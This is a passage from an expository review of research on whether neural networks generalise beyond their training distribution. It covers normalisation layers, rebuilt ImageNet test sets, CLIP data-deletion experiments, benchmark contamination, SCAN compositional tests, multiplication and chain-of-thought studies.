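Most transformers use layer normalisation, which the networks in Xu's theorem lack. It rescales the numbers in a layer so that their average is zero and their spread is fixed, however large they were before. Ziomek and colleagues prove that a single such layer anywhere in a very wide, fully connected network keeps the network's expected output within a fixed bound, however far the input is from the training data. Experiments on small networks matched this result, as the outputs of plain networks continued in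 a straight line while those of networks with one normalisation layer soon levelled off.

Levelling off outside the training range can improve predictions or make them worse. Ziomek and colleagues trained networks on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and tested them on larger ones. On the larger proteins, networks with a normalisation layer explained about 50% of the variation in the property being predicted, compared with 31% for plain networks, although the two performed nearly equally on small proteins. But the normalised networks also levelled off when the true relationship was a straight line, which a plain ReLU network can continue correctly.

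In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) gave transformers some points on the graph of a polynomial and asked for its value at another point. Some researchers believe that transformers solve such problems by using a general method instead of interpolating. One such method is least squares, which finds the polynomial that best fits the points. Least squares is exact here at any scale, because the points contain no noise. If the transformers had learned it, multiplying all the coefficients by a constant should not affect their accuracy, so the test controls for difficulty.

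The networks trained on coefficients between −1 and 1. For straight-line functions, the average squared error was 0.000009 when the test coefficients were in the same range, 0.04 when they ranged twice as widely, 4.29 at five times and 27.06 at ten times. The larger answers account for some of this increase, but not most of it. Always answering zero would give an error of about 44 at the widest range, so the network went from nearly perfect to not much better than that.

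Interpolation by similarity doesn't predict these figures either. Naim and colleagues gave the same points to a kernel method that weights examples by their closeness, and its error rose only from 0.002 at the familiar scale to 0.230 at the widest. The transformers' error was far lower at the familiar scale but over a hundred times higher at the widest. A critic who had forecast failure would be right, but neither a general rule nor a standard similarity formula predicts how large the failure is.

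Naim and colleagues first point to the normalisation just before the output, which limits how large an answer can be. As the correct values grew, the predictions levelled off at a fixed upper or lower limit. This differs from both Xu's straight line and Kang's constant, which would be zero here because positive and negative coefficients were equally common. When they trained a transformer without the final normalisation, the limit disappeared but the error still rose sharply. They also found that the network came to rely on only a few of the points in the prompt. These were small transformers trained only on polynomials, so the result shows how the design tends to behave, but not how a model trained on a large share of all text will behave.

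### Three kinds of test

Researchers have tested the claim on larger models in three ways. In tests of distribution shift, the test items come from a different source than the training data, and the claim predicts that accuracy will fall as the items get further from that data. In tests of compositional novelty, every part of a test item occurred in training but the combination did not, and the claim predicts that the model will fail on the combination even when it handles each part. Counterfactual variants change one rule or default of a familiar task so that the usual answer becomes wrong, and the claim predicts that the model will do much worse than on an equally hard task with the usual rules.

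## Distribution shift: does accuracy fall with distance from the training data?

Testing whether accuracy falls with distance from the training data requires measuring that distance, but few studies of distribution shift measure it. In most, researchers train a network on one dataset, test it on another and call the second out of distribution, often only because it is a different dataset. The second dataset may simply be harder, or it may contain much that the network has already seen.

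### Rebuilt test sets

By 2019, researchers had been comparing image classifiers on the same ImageNet test pictures for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took pictures uploaded in a similar period to Flickr, the original source, and paid online workers to check the labels. With 10,000 new pictures, chance alone should have changed a model's accuracy by no more than about one percentage point, but accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 points. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. On a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points.

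Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because their new pictures were slightly harder, not because years of tuning had fitted the models to the old test pictures. If tuning were the cause, the newest models, which had benefited from the most tuning, should have lost the most accuracy. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and each point of accuracy gained on the old ImageNet pictures came with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new ones. When the researchers used only the easiest pictures they had collected, the models regained their original accuracy almost exactly.

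They had tried to prevent this by matching the new set to the old one on the share of workers who agreed that each picture showed the labelled object. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that this matching was flawed because, with only about ten workers per picture, some pictures scored high by luck.

Engstrom and colleagues illustrate the flaw with two piles of coins, one rigged to land heads every time and one fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that land heads on all ten. These coins now have the same record as the rigged ones, but only about half of them will land heads on the next flip. Similarly, Flickr's unsorted pictures were on average less clear than ImageNet's, so a high score for one of them was more likely to be luck. When 40 new workers looked at each picture, average agreement was 85.2%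 for the old set and 80.7% for the new one. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for the flaw, about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

Most of the drop therefore came from a difference in difficulty, so it would be a mistake to cite all of it as evidence that networks fail on unfamiliar pictures. The episode also shows that matching difficulty is hard, even for a careful team trying to do so.

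Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested more than 3,000 trained models, each on pictures from its training source and on pictures from elsewhere, such as satellite images from later years or wildlife photographs from cameras in new places. When they plotted one accuracy against the other on suitably stretched axes, the models usually fell close to a straight line. For ImageNet and its rebuilt test set, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation between models. Training for longer or on more data from the same source moved a model along the line but not off it.

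Nearest-neighbour classifiers and kernel machines, which rely on similarity to stored examples, fell on the same lines as deep networks. If deep networks had some further ability to handle new kinds of picture, one might expect them to lie above those lines. Deep networks were more accurate on both kinds of test, but no more accurate on the new pictures than their accuracy on familiar ones would suggest. This fits both the critics' view and the explanation that the new test sets were harder for every method.

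Miller and colleagues also found exceptions, including the task of detecting tumours in tissue slides from a hospital that was not in the training data. Among models that were 95% accurate on slides from familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. These models all had the same training data and were tested on the same slides, so a forecast based only on the distance between the two would have been the same for all of them. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the usual pattern, so that the models that do best on familiar data do worst elsewhere.

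### Deleting training pictures

The surest way to control for difficulty is to keep the test pictures the same and change the training data. Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues did this twice with CLIP, a type of model OpenAI introduced in 2021. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions and classifies a new picture by choosing the caption that fits best. It did far better than earlier networks on sketches and paintings of ImageNet objects. Researchers had treated these pictures as out of distribution because ImageNet is mostly photographs, but CLIP's training pictures came from all over the internet, where sketches and paintings are common.

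The first study, *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023), used LAION-400M, a public collection of some 400 million captioned pictures. It measured the similarity of two pictures by comparing their embeddings in a CLIP model. Accuracy was 35% on test sketches with no close match in the training data (a similarity of 0.38) and up to 69% on sketches with a near-duplicate there. The critics predict this decline, but unusual sketches may also be harder to recognize for other reasons.

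So they deleted the close matches and retrained CLIP from scratch. For each test sketch, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, then removed from CLIP's training data every picture that was more similar to the sketch than that one. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million pictures and left CLIP with no closer match to any test sketch than a network trained on ImageNet would have.

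Accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. Judging by networks trained on ImageNet alone, a model with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would be expected to score about 14% on the sketches. On a mixed set of paintings, cartoons and other renderings, the same procedure lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. These results refute the idea that accuracy depends mainly on distance to the nearest training example, at least by this measure of similarity.

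However, deleting the closest matches to a sketch of a dog leaves sketches of cats and chairs in the training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues pointed this out themselves and said that a test of true out-of-distribution performance would have to remove every image in the style being tested. They doubted that anyone could define which images those are, asking whether a tattoo or a small sketch on an object in a photograph should count.

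The following year, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) sorted pictures by texture, counting those with fine, realistic texture as natural and those with flat or simplified texture as renditions. The team labelled 19,000 training pictures by hand and used most of them to train classifiers that sorted the rest of the training pictures. They kept only the pictures classified with the most confidence, which left 57 million natural pictures and 16 million renditions. They also removed misplaced pictures from the test sets, then trained CLIP on several collections of the same size.

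| Training data (57 million pictures) | Accuracy on natural pictures | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pictures only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural pictures and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random selection from the whole collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as CLIP trained with them, although it was slightly better on natural pictures. The test pictures were the same each time, so their difficulty can't explain the difference. A larger training set doesn't seem to help, since accuracy on renditions fell by about the same proportion with anywhere from 4 million to 57 million training pictures.

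The two studies' results differ because they removed different images from the training data. After the 2023 study's deletions, the data still contained at least 11 million renditions. CLIP evidently needs to have seen many sketches, but not a close match for each test sketch. A different test would be whether CLIP can recognise a sketched dog after training on photographs of dogs and sketches of only other animals, which would be a new combination of familiar parts.

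After the first result, a critic who had predicted failure in 2023 could have said that the relevant distance was style all along. Without a further test, that reply would have been ad hoc. The second study did test the revised claim, since it could have found no drop. Its result is the best evidence from images that networks depend on what their training data covers.

Even so, 17.8% is far better than guessing among hundreds of categories, so some of what CLIP learned from photographs carried over to drawings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that models trained on a larger number of natural pictures needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

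### Materials that only seem new

Researchers can also overestimate how far their test items are from the training data. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, examined models that predict the properties of crystals. In each of more than 700 tasks, they left a group of materials out of training, such as everything containing magnesium or every crystal with a certain symmetry, and tested the model on that group.

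Most of the tasks were easy. The main property predicted was formation energy, the energy absorbed or released when elements combine into a material. In 85% of the tasks that left a single element out of the training data, the neural network ALIGNN explained more than 95% of the variation in this energy. Boosted decision trees, a much simpler method, did so in 68% of them.

To see where the left-out materials lay among the training materials, Li and colleagues then reduced each model's description of the materials to a two-dimensional map and measured how densely the training materials covered each part of it. In one task, the models trained on crystals with up to four elements and had to make predictions for those with five or more. Earlier researchers had presented this as an emergent ability of large models. On the map, 92% of these more complex crystals fell in well-covered regions. But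 when the researchers left out oxygen, 87% of the oxygen compounds fell outside the covered regions, and the predictions for those were almost worthless.

More training data helped only when the training set already covered the test materials. For crystals with five or more elements, the error fell steadily as the training set grew. But for hydrogen compounds, the error grew about fivefold as the training set, which contained no hydrogen, went from 10,000 to a million materials.

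Li and colleagues conclude that most supposed out-of-distribution tests measure only the ability to interpolate. Their measure of coverage doesn't use the correct energies of the left-out materials, so they avoid the circularity of relabelling every success as interpolation. The measure also picked out exceptions within the failed tasks. About 13% of the hydrogen compounds in one database were in covered regions, and the model predicted those fairly well.

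The measure relies on two-dimensional maps, though, which can mislead, as Balestriero and colleagues warned. For the neural networks, the map also starts from an embedding that the network itself learned. The decision trees provide a partial check because they use descriptions designed by people. When the researchers left out a whole row of the periodic table, 93% of the left-out materials were still in regions that the training data covered. Within that task, the average error fell as coverage increased, but coverage was a poor guide to the error for any single material.

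As with Marcus's binary digits, the encoding affects what counts as new. Most of the models describe an element by properties such as its electronegativity and its place in the periodic table, so an element missing from the training data can still lie between its neighbours. A language model that read text descriptions of the crystals performed worst on most of the single-element tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that it treats each element's symbol as a separate word, which doesn't by itself indicate which other elements behave similarly.

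### Marcus's conjecture about GPT-3

On 4 July 2021, during the dispute with LeCun, Marcus conjectured that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 fails on items far from its training set. OpenAI had not released the training data, so he asked groups with open data to test the idea.

Seven months later, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) published something close to such a test in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*. They studied GPT-J, which has six billion weights, and two smaller models, all trained on the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte collection of text. They counted how often each number occurs in the Pile, then asked the models to multiply common numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50. A model that has learned to multiply should do about as well with 23 as with 24, but GPT-J's accuracy with the two differed by more than 20 percentage points.

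They summarised the effect as a gap, the accuracy for the most frequent tenth of the numbers minus the accuracy for the least frequent tenth. With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of the multiplications right, with a gap of 77.6 points, and 88.2% of the additions right, with a gap of 16.8 points. With eight worked examples, it converted decades to years with 99.6% accuracy and no gap.

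If the questions were equally hard, a gap of 77.6 points would show that GPT-J did not apply one method of multiplication equally well to every number. But common numbers probably include many round ones, such as 10, 20 and 50, which are also easier for people to multiply. Razeghi and colleagues say they are not making a causal claim and that they may have missed other explanations of this kind.

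Frequency is also different from distance. Even the rarer numbers in the study occur millions of times in the Pile, so the test compared common numbers with very common ones. Accuracy varied a great deal within the training distribution, as Bonnasse-Gahot found for pictures, but the test provides little evidence about items far outside it.

Razeghi and colleagues suggest that the gap vanished on the decades task because the task is so simple, since one only has to add a zero. They also suggest that they may not have counted the right frequency. One could use this second explanation to dismiss any missing gap unless someone names the right frequency beforehand. A missing gap also wouldn't prove that a model reasons, since a model that had memorised the whole multiplication table would show no gap either.

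A link between accuracy and frequency is much less surprising for facts. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed OLMo, a language model with open training data, through its training. The more often a fact occurred in the data, the more likely OLMo was to recall it, and this pattern appeared early in training. But no general rule gives the year a library opened, so a person who had never read the date wouldn't know it either. This result therefore can't show that networks lack an ability that people have.

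Testing whether exposure causes success requires controlling exposure. Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, trained small transformers on 100 invented facts, each a pair of symbols placed in sequences of filler symbols. Each fact appeared in one to nine of the ten kinds of sequence. When facts appeared in very few kinds, some networks never learned to recall them in the others, however long they trained. When facts appeared in more kinds, the networks learned to do so if they trained for long enough. The researchers assigned facts to sequences at random, so this difference is unlikely to come from some facts being harder than others.

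Unvaried training data made failure likely, but a network's starting point also mattered. Behnia and colleagues took the first and last layers from a network that had trained on varied data and put them into a new one. The remaining layers then learned to recall facts in new sequences, even though they trained on the same unvaried data as the networks that had failed.

### Tracing answers to training documents

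Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to identify which training documents a model relies on for a given answer. They studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line through two points.

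For every answer, they ranked 5 million training documents by influence. This is an estimate of how much the log-probability of the answer would rise if the document had counted for slightly more in training:

influence = −∇log p(answer)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(document).

Each ∇ is a list of sensitivities, one for each network weight, L is the loss on the document, and H describes the curvature of the loss as the weights change. Apart from H, the expression is close to the overlap that Domingos used as his kernel. Unlike his formula, the ranking of documents could have supported either side. The top documents should contain the answers if the models retrieve stored answers, whereas if the models have learned a method, the top documents should show that method and the same ones should help with many questions of the same type.

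For factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For reasoning questions, the answer appeared there twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. A search found steps of the solution to 13 of 20 arithmetic questions in documents that had little influence, so the answers weren't simply missing from the documents.

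The influential documents often explained a method instead. Documents that gave the formula for a slope, or code to calculate it, were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others. This pattern was mostly absent for control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning.

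The 5 million documents are only a sample of the training data. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have relied on rare documents that contain the answers but were not in the sample. They consider this unlikely for sums with such small numbers. They also left out the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions, and they chose types of question that the models answered correctly at least 80% of the time.

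The study is good evidence against the idea that these models piece together stored answers. It is weaker evidence against the claim that networks work only within their training distribution. Calculating a slope is a standard school exercise that the training data demonstrates many times, so none of the questions was far from the data in the sense Marcus meant. A closer test of his conjecture would remove every document about slopes from the training data and retrain the model, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did with renditions.

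*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports an experiment that added data instead of deleting it. Language models were trained first on structured but meaningless sequences, then on ordinary text, computer code or mathematics. Training on the sequences improved what the models learned from the later material. The two share no subject matter, so the benefit must come from a more general structure they have in common. A critic who attributes the benefit to similarity would need a measure of similarity that captures this structure.

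### Contamination

In most studies of language models, "out of distribution" means only that the test data differ from the data used in the last stage of training. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, 2025) further trained two families of language models, OLMo2 and OPT, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used up to 128 examples from a single dataset and tested the models on seven others. After training on one of these datasets, the largest OPT model scored 86.0% on another but 49.7% on a third, where guessing would score 50%, even though both tests were out of distribution by the usual definition.

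They also tested whether doing well on one unfamiliar test set goes with doing well on another. At several points during training, they predicted a model's accuracy on each unfamiliar set from its accuracy on the familiar one, then recorded how far the real score was above or below the prediction. These differences rose and fell together for some pairs of test sets and moved in opposite directions for others, and the pattern for a given pair could differ between models. Handling unfamiliar data therefore doesn't seem to be a single skill, and a critic can't safely generalise from one failed test.

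Boglioni and colleagues could not establish whether the models had already seen the test sets in their original training. OLMo2's training data is public, so this can be checked in principle, but searching so much text directly proved harder than they had expected. Statistical methods for detecting contamination were inconclusive in most cases, although they suggested that the models had not memorised the tests outright.

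Researchers may eventually be able to use a model's weights to estimate how familiar an input is. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) compared the structure of facts inside OLMo and GPT-J with counts of terms in their training text, and found hints of the training data in that structure. This could help with models that have public weights but secret training data.

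Searching for exact copies would not be enough in any case. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) looked for test questions in the open training data of Olmo 3, a later model in the same series. Its developers tried hard to filter out duplicates, but the data still contained many items that matched test questions in meaning. When the researchers trained models further on such duplicates, accuracy on MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as short stories, rose by up to 22 points, while accuracy on a control test stayed flat.

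The improvement extended to MuSR puzzles whose duplicates the models had not trained on, so they had learned more than a list of answers. It didn't extend to the control test, which is roughly what the critics would predict. But with programming problems, training on duplicates from one test, MBPP, also raised scores on another, HumanEval. The models may have learned something general about programming, or the two tests may be very similar. We can't tell which from the scores alone, because they don't measure how similar the tests are.

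## New combinations of familiar parts

Suppose a network has learned the commands "walk", "walk twice" and "jump", but "jump twice" was not in its training data. "Jump twice" is an example of compositional novelty, a new combination of familiar parts.

New combinations of familiar parts make a clearer test than pictures or text from a new source. If the network gets "jump twice" wrong, an unknown word can't be the reason. Anyone with the training data can check beforehand that the combination is missing. For a learner who knows the rule, "jump twice" is no harder than "walk twice", so the familiar command controls for difficulty. A network that has learned the rule should get both right, whereas the claim that networks merely interpolate predicts failure on "jump twice".

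### Commands and actions

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, the best-known test of this kind. A network reads a command in simplified English and writes out the actions that the command calls for. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means turn left, turn left, jump, walk, walk, walk. SCAN's thirteen words can be combined into 20,910 commands.

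They trained recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and were then the standard method for machine translation. When they split the commands at random and trained on 80% of them, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. Even with training on only 4% of the commands, accuracy was about 93%. None of the test commands had appeared in training, but the longer phrases within them usually had.

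Lake and Baroni then trained the networks on "jump" only on its own, together with every command for the other verbs. On longer commands containing "jump", the best of 180 network designs got 1.2% right. In the same test with "turn left", the best design got 90.3%. In training, the jump action appeared only in the answer to "jump", while the action of turning left also appeared in the answers to commands such as "walk left". The networks had therefore seen how turning left fits among other actions, which probably explains the difference.

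To address the possible objection that nothing in the data indicated that "jump" was the same sort of word as "walk", Lake and Baroni added some longer "jump" commands to the training set. Accuracy on the remaining "jump" commands was 38.3% with eight added commands, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. A learner that had found the rule for "twice" from the other verbs should not need so many. The networks were clearly generalising, but gradually, as they were trained on more examples.

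*Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) avoided the objection by using only words that had already appeared in combinations. "Jump", "around" and "right" had each been combined with other words, and only "jump around right" was new. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), the networks generalised considerably better on these tests but still didn't learn the rules. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. If so, a high score would also prove less than it seems to.

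### Measuring how new the combinations are

Each SCAN test withholds one kind of combination that the researchers picked by hand. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, found a way to measure the novelty of a whole test set. They calculate a divergence,

D = 1 − Σ_k p_k^α · q_k^(1−α),

where p_k is the share of item k in the training set and q_k its share in the test set. If all the shares are the same, D is 0. If the two sets have nothing in common, D is 1.

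They calculate D once for the parts and once for the combinations. For parts they set α to 0.5, which treats the two sets alike. For combinations they set it to 0.1, because whether a combination occurs in training matters more than how often. A good test of compositional novelty has near-zero divergence for parts and high divergence for combinations.

Take an invented example with four commands:

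| Command | Share of training set | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|
| walk twice | 45% | 5% |
| jump left | 45% | 5% |
| walk left | 5% | 45% |
| jump twice | 5% | 45% |

Each of the four words makes up a quarter of the words in both sets, so the divergence for parts is 1 − 4 × 0.25 = 0. For combinations it is

1 − 2 × (0.45^0.1 × 0.05^0.9) − 2 × (0.05^0.1 × 0.45^0.9) ≈ 0.15.

This is low because even a few examples of "jump twice" give a network the chance to learn it. With α at 0.5, the figure would be 0.40. If we train only on the first two commands, in equal shares, and test only on the other two, the divergence for combinations rises to 1 and the divergence for parts stays at 0.

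Keysers and colleagues applied the measure to 239,357 questions, many about films, that a network had to translate into database queries. A network might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", then be tested on "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" A set of 443 rules had generated the questions and queries, so the researchers could treat the rules as the parts and count their combinations.

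They trained three types of network on about 96,000 questions each. With a random division of the data, accuracy was between 97% and 99%. When they raised the divergence for combinations to about 0.7 while keeping the divergence for parts at 0.02 or less, accuracy fell to between 15% and 19%. At intermediate levels, accuracy declined as the divergence for combinations rose. That divergence accounted for 81–88% of the variation in accuracy.

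This is some of the best evidence for the critics. The measure of distance comes from the data alone, and accuracy fell as that distance grew. The control for difficulty is good but not perfect, since the questions in the most divergent test sets were somewhat longer than those in training. Keysers and colleagues found that differences in length accounted for only 11–22% of the variation. The main limitation is that measuring distance this way requires knowing the rules that generated the data, and nobody has a list of those rules for ordinary text.

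### Practice with many small languages

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, changed the training of a standard transformer, giving it 100,000 short exercises, each in a different invented language. In one language, "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean "repeat the previous item three times", so "dax fep" means three red circles. Because the meanings changed from one exercise to the next, the network could not store them in its weights and had to work them out from the examples in each exercise.

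They then gave the network and 25 people the same 14 examples of an unfamiliar language and asked for translations of ten new phrases. People gave the answer that the rules require 80.7% of the time. The most successful of the trained networks did so 82.4% of the time when they sampled its answers in proportion to their probability, and 100% of the time when it gave its most probable answer. The result for people bears on the word "merely" because it shows that people also make mistakes when they recombine familiar parts. A common mistake was to translate every word as a single circle, including words that meant an operation.

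The SCAN experiments used a simpler version of the method that kept reassigning the meanings of the existing words. The table compares the errors of a transformer trained this way with those of the same kind of transformer after ordinary training.

| New combinations in the SCAN test | Errors after ordinary training | Errors after training with changing meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Longer commands with "jump" | 99.27% | 0.22% |
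| Commands with "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
| Commands with "opposite right" | 100% | 0.06% |

These results refute the prediction that all networks fail on new combinations of familiar parts. They also show that the network's design did not cause the earlier failures.

The new method got every item wrong on another SCAN test, which requires longer action sequences than any in training. Lake and Baroni conclude that the network succeeds when a new exercise resembles those it has practised, even if the items within it are new. The network therefore still seems to depend on its training distribution, though the distribution that matters is one of tasks.

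### Multiplication

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested large language models on problems that combine many simple steps. Long multiplication, for instance, requires only one-digit products, sums and carries. GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59% of the time. The researchers also trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. It still failed on larger ones when they trained it to write out the steps, or when they continued training for about 60 passes through the data.

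To find out why, Dziri and colleagues drew each calculation as a graph of steps and counted how often pieces of the graph had occurred in training. Pieces from problems the model got right had occurred much more often. They also looked at products of a four-digit and a two-digit number, a size not in the training data. When the final answer was correct, the written steps still contained at least one error in 82.3% of cases. This is hard to explain if the model was carrying out the method. Dziri and colleagues conclude that the models match fragments of familiar calculations.

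The failure on larger problems is weaker evidence, because a model that had learned the method but made occasional errors would also become less accurate as problems grew. Dziri and colleagues prove that small errors accumulate. If each of n independent steps has a probability ε of going wrong, the probability that all of them go right is (1 − ε)^n. A model that applies the correct rule but slips in 1% of steps would solve 37% of problems with 100 steps and less than 1% of problems with 500.

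Later models also do better. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models solve more than 90% of three-digit multiplications without writing any steps, though five-digit ones done this way are still too hard for the leading models. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), two types of non-transformer network learned addition from five-digit examples, using an external memory as a tool. They then added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly, and they remained highly accurate when multiplying very long numbers by one- or two-digit numbers. Errors evidently don't have to accumulate, so the limit Dziri and colleagues found in GPT-3 does not apply to all networks.

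### Predicting which combinations will fail

*Faith and Fate* counted graph pieces to explain failures after they occurred. Chang and colleagues compute coverage from the training set to predict which combinations a network should learn easily. Their task uses two hidden tables, and an opening pair of symbols leads to the answer through an intermediate symbol. An example is compositionally novel if both of its table entries occurred in training, but never together.

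With 50 symbols, about 61,000 inputs have table entries that both occur in training. A training set of 5,000 examples already contains at least one piece of evidence for each new combination among them, so an ideal learner could get them all right. The networks needed about 20,000 examples, when they went abruptly from failure to nearly perfect accuracy.

Chang and colleagues also derived how the required amount of data grows with the number of symbols, n. It is proportional to n^c, apart from slower-growing factors, with

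c = 2.5 − 0.5/k,

where k is the number of times a learner must see two pairs of symbols behave alike before it treats them as interchangeable. The measured exponent was 2.26, close to the value for k = 2. Doubling the number of symbols therefore multiplies the data needed by about 4.8, while the number of possible inputs grows eightfold. So the networks can leave a growing share of the combinations unseen, but they still need far more examples than someone would who had the two tables.

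In a variant of the task, the second symbol also feeds into the second table, so two opening pairs that give the same intermediate symbol are interchangeable only if they share that second symbol. The method therefore makes a more specific prediction, that networks will fail to treat pairs with the same intermediate symbol alike. They failed even when the training set contained most possible combinations. After 36,000 passes through the data, one network reached 96% accuracy but still had no single internal representation for each intermediate symbol. Training networks to write out the intermediate symbol reduced the problem but did not remove it.

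These results favour the view that networks match patterns, though they could have counted against it. But the tables were random, so the networks had little else to use. Chang and colleagues point out that ordinary language has regularities that could help a network go beyond pattern matching, such as the same operation recurring at several steps.

### Reasoning step by step

Current language models often write out intermediate steps before answering, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) proposes that models imitate the steps in their training data, so the steps help less the more a question differs from that data. The researchers trained language models from scratch on artificial data, so they knew the training distribution exactly, then changed the task, length or format of the questions. They conclude that the reasoning is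 "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. This supports the slogan, although accumulated errors could also explain failures on longer questions.

In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that such failures can depend on how much of its own working a network can read. They used nested calculations that keep only the last digit of each result, such as add(square(double(2)), 1). Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7.

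They trained two transformers with the same six-layer design on the same calculations. One used ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning and read everything written so far. The other was recursive: it started a separate text for each subproblem, read only that text, and passed back only the answer. In training, the full working was never longer than 595 tokens, the units of text that a model reads.

| Length of the working, as a multiple of the training limit | Accuracy when reading all the working | Accuracy when reading only the current subproblem |
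|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 14.2% | 99.6% |
| 3 to 5 | 10.1% | 92.4% |
| More than 5 | 9.7% | 76.4% |

The first network's accuracy soon fell to about 10%, no better than guessing a digit. The calculations were the same for both networks, so a larger number of steps can't by itself explain the collapse. The recursive network had seen most of the subproblems before, and only their arrangement was new. Its accuracy dropped mainly at the greatest lengths, where some individual pages were longer than any in training.

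Yang and colleagues then investigated what the network that read everything had learned instead. They built six training sets in which an irrelevant feature of the working, such as a number deep inside the calculation, always matched the answer. In the test problems, the feature and the answer no longer matched. The network got between 0.3% and 14.7% of these problems right, and in 70–99% of cases it gave the answer that matched the irrelevant feature. The recursive network scored between 86% and 99.7%, but this is less impressive than it sounds, because its pages did not show the feature.

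The first network had learned a simple rule that fitted every training example but was wrong, much as Marcus's network in effect learned to end every number with 0. Its errors don't match those expected of a model that blends its nearest examples. Yang and colleagues argue that training favours the simplest rule consistent with the data, and that hiding irrelevant text eliminates many of the wrong rules. They prove that if a network reads only the current subproblem and answers it correctly in training, it will also answer it correctly inside any larger problem. The proof doesn't extend to new subproblems. Their results therefore count against the slogan as a claim about whole problems, but are compatible with it as a claim about subproblems.

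A critic can say that the designers supplied the important assumption, as with the convolutional network that copied odd numbers. Here, the assumption is that a subproblem's answer doesn't depend on its surroundings.

### When a larger vocabulary leads to a rule

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) found that varied data can lead a network to learn a general rule without any such help from its design. Their networks saw three tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB, then two new tokens, and had to complete the second group in the same pattern. After "cup tree tree", for example, "lamp shoe" should continue with "shoe".

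A network can solve many such items from statistics about particular tokens. To test whether it represented the roles A and B separately from the tokens, Li and Webb altered its internal activity at the third token, replacing the average pattern for one role with the average pattern for the other. If the network relied on roles, its answer should switch to the one the opposite rule gives. They called the share of cases where this happened the flip rate.

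The flip rate was 0% for networks trained with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, 5% with 100, and close to 100% with 500 or more. The networks trained with 100 tokens still solved new items, so they must have used another method. When Li and Webb trained on ten rules instead of two, the flip rate at 100 tokens rose from 5% to 95%. Training for much longer also raised it.

They also tested compositional novelty in a case where the two hypotheses predict opposite answers. During training, each token appeared only as A or only as B. In the test they reversed the roles, so the tokens and roles were familiar but the pairings were new. A network will answer correctly if it has learned the pattern, but incorrectly if it has learned which tokens go with which role. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 failed, while those with larger vocabularies did well.

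Each hypothesis was therefore correct for some of the networks. With both small and large vocabularies, a test token had appeared in only one role, so a forecast based on that token's history would have been the same. The outcome depended on how varied the rest of the training data was, and variety is not part of the slogan.

The design of the network mattered much less. Li and Webb removed, one at a time, three features of transformers that seemed useful for handling abstract roles. The flip rate stayed at 100% in two cases and was about 90% in the third. Simpler networks without the transformer's attention mechanism also learned the pattern, and they also needed a large vocabulary.

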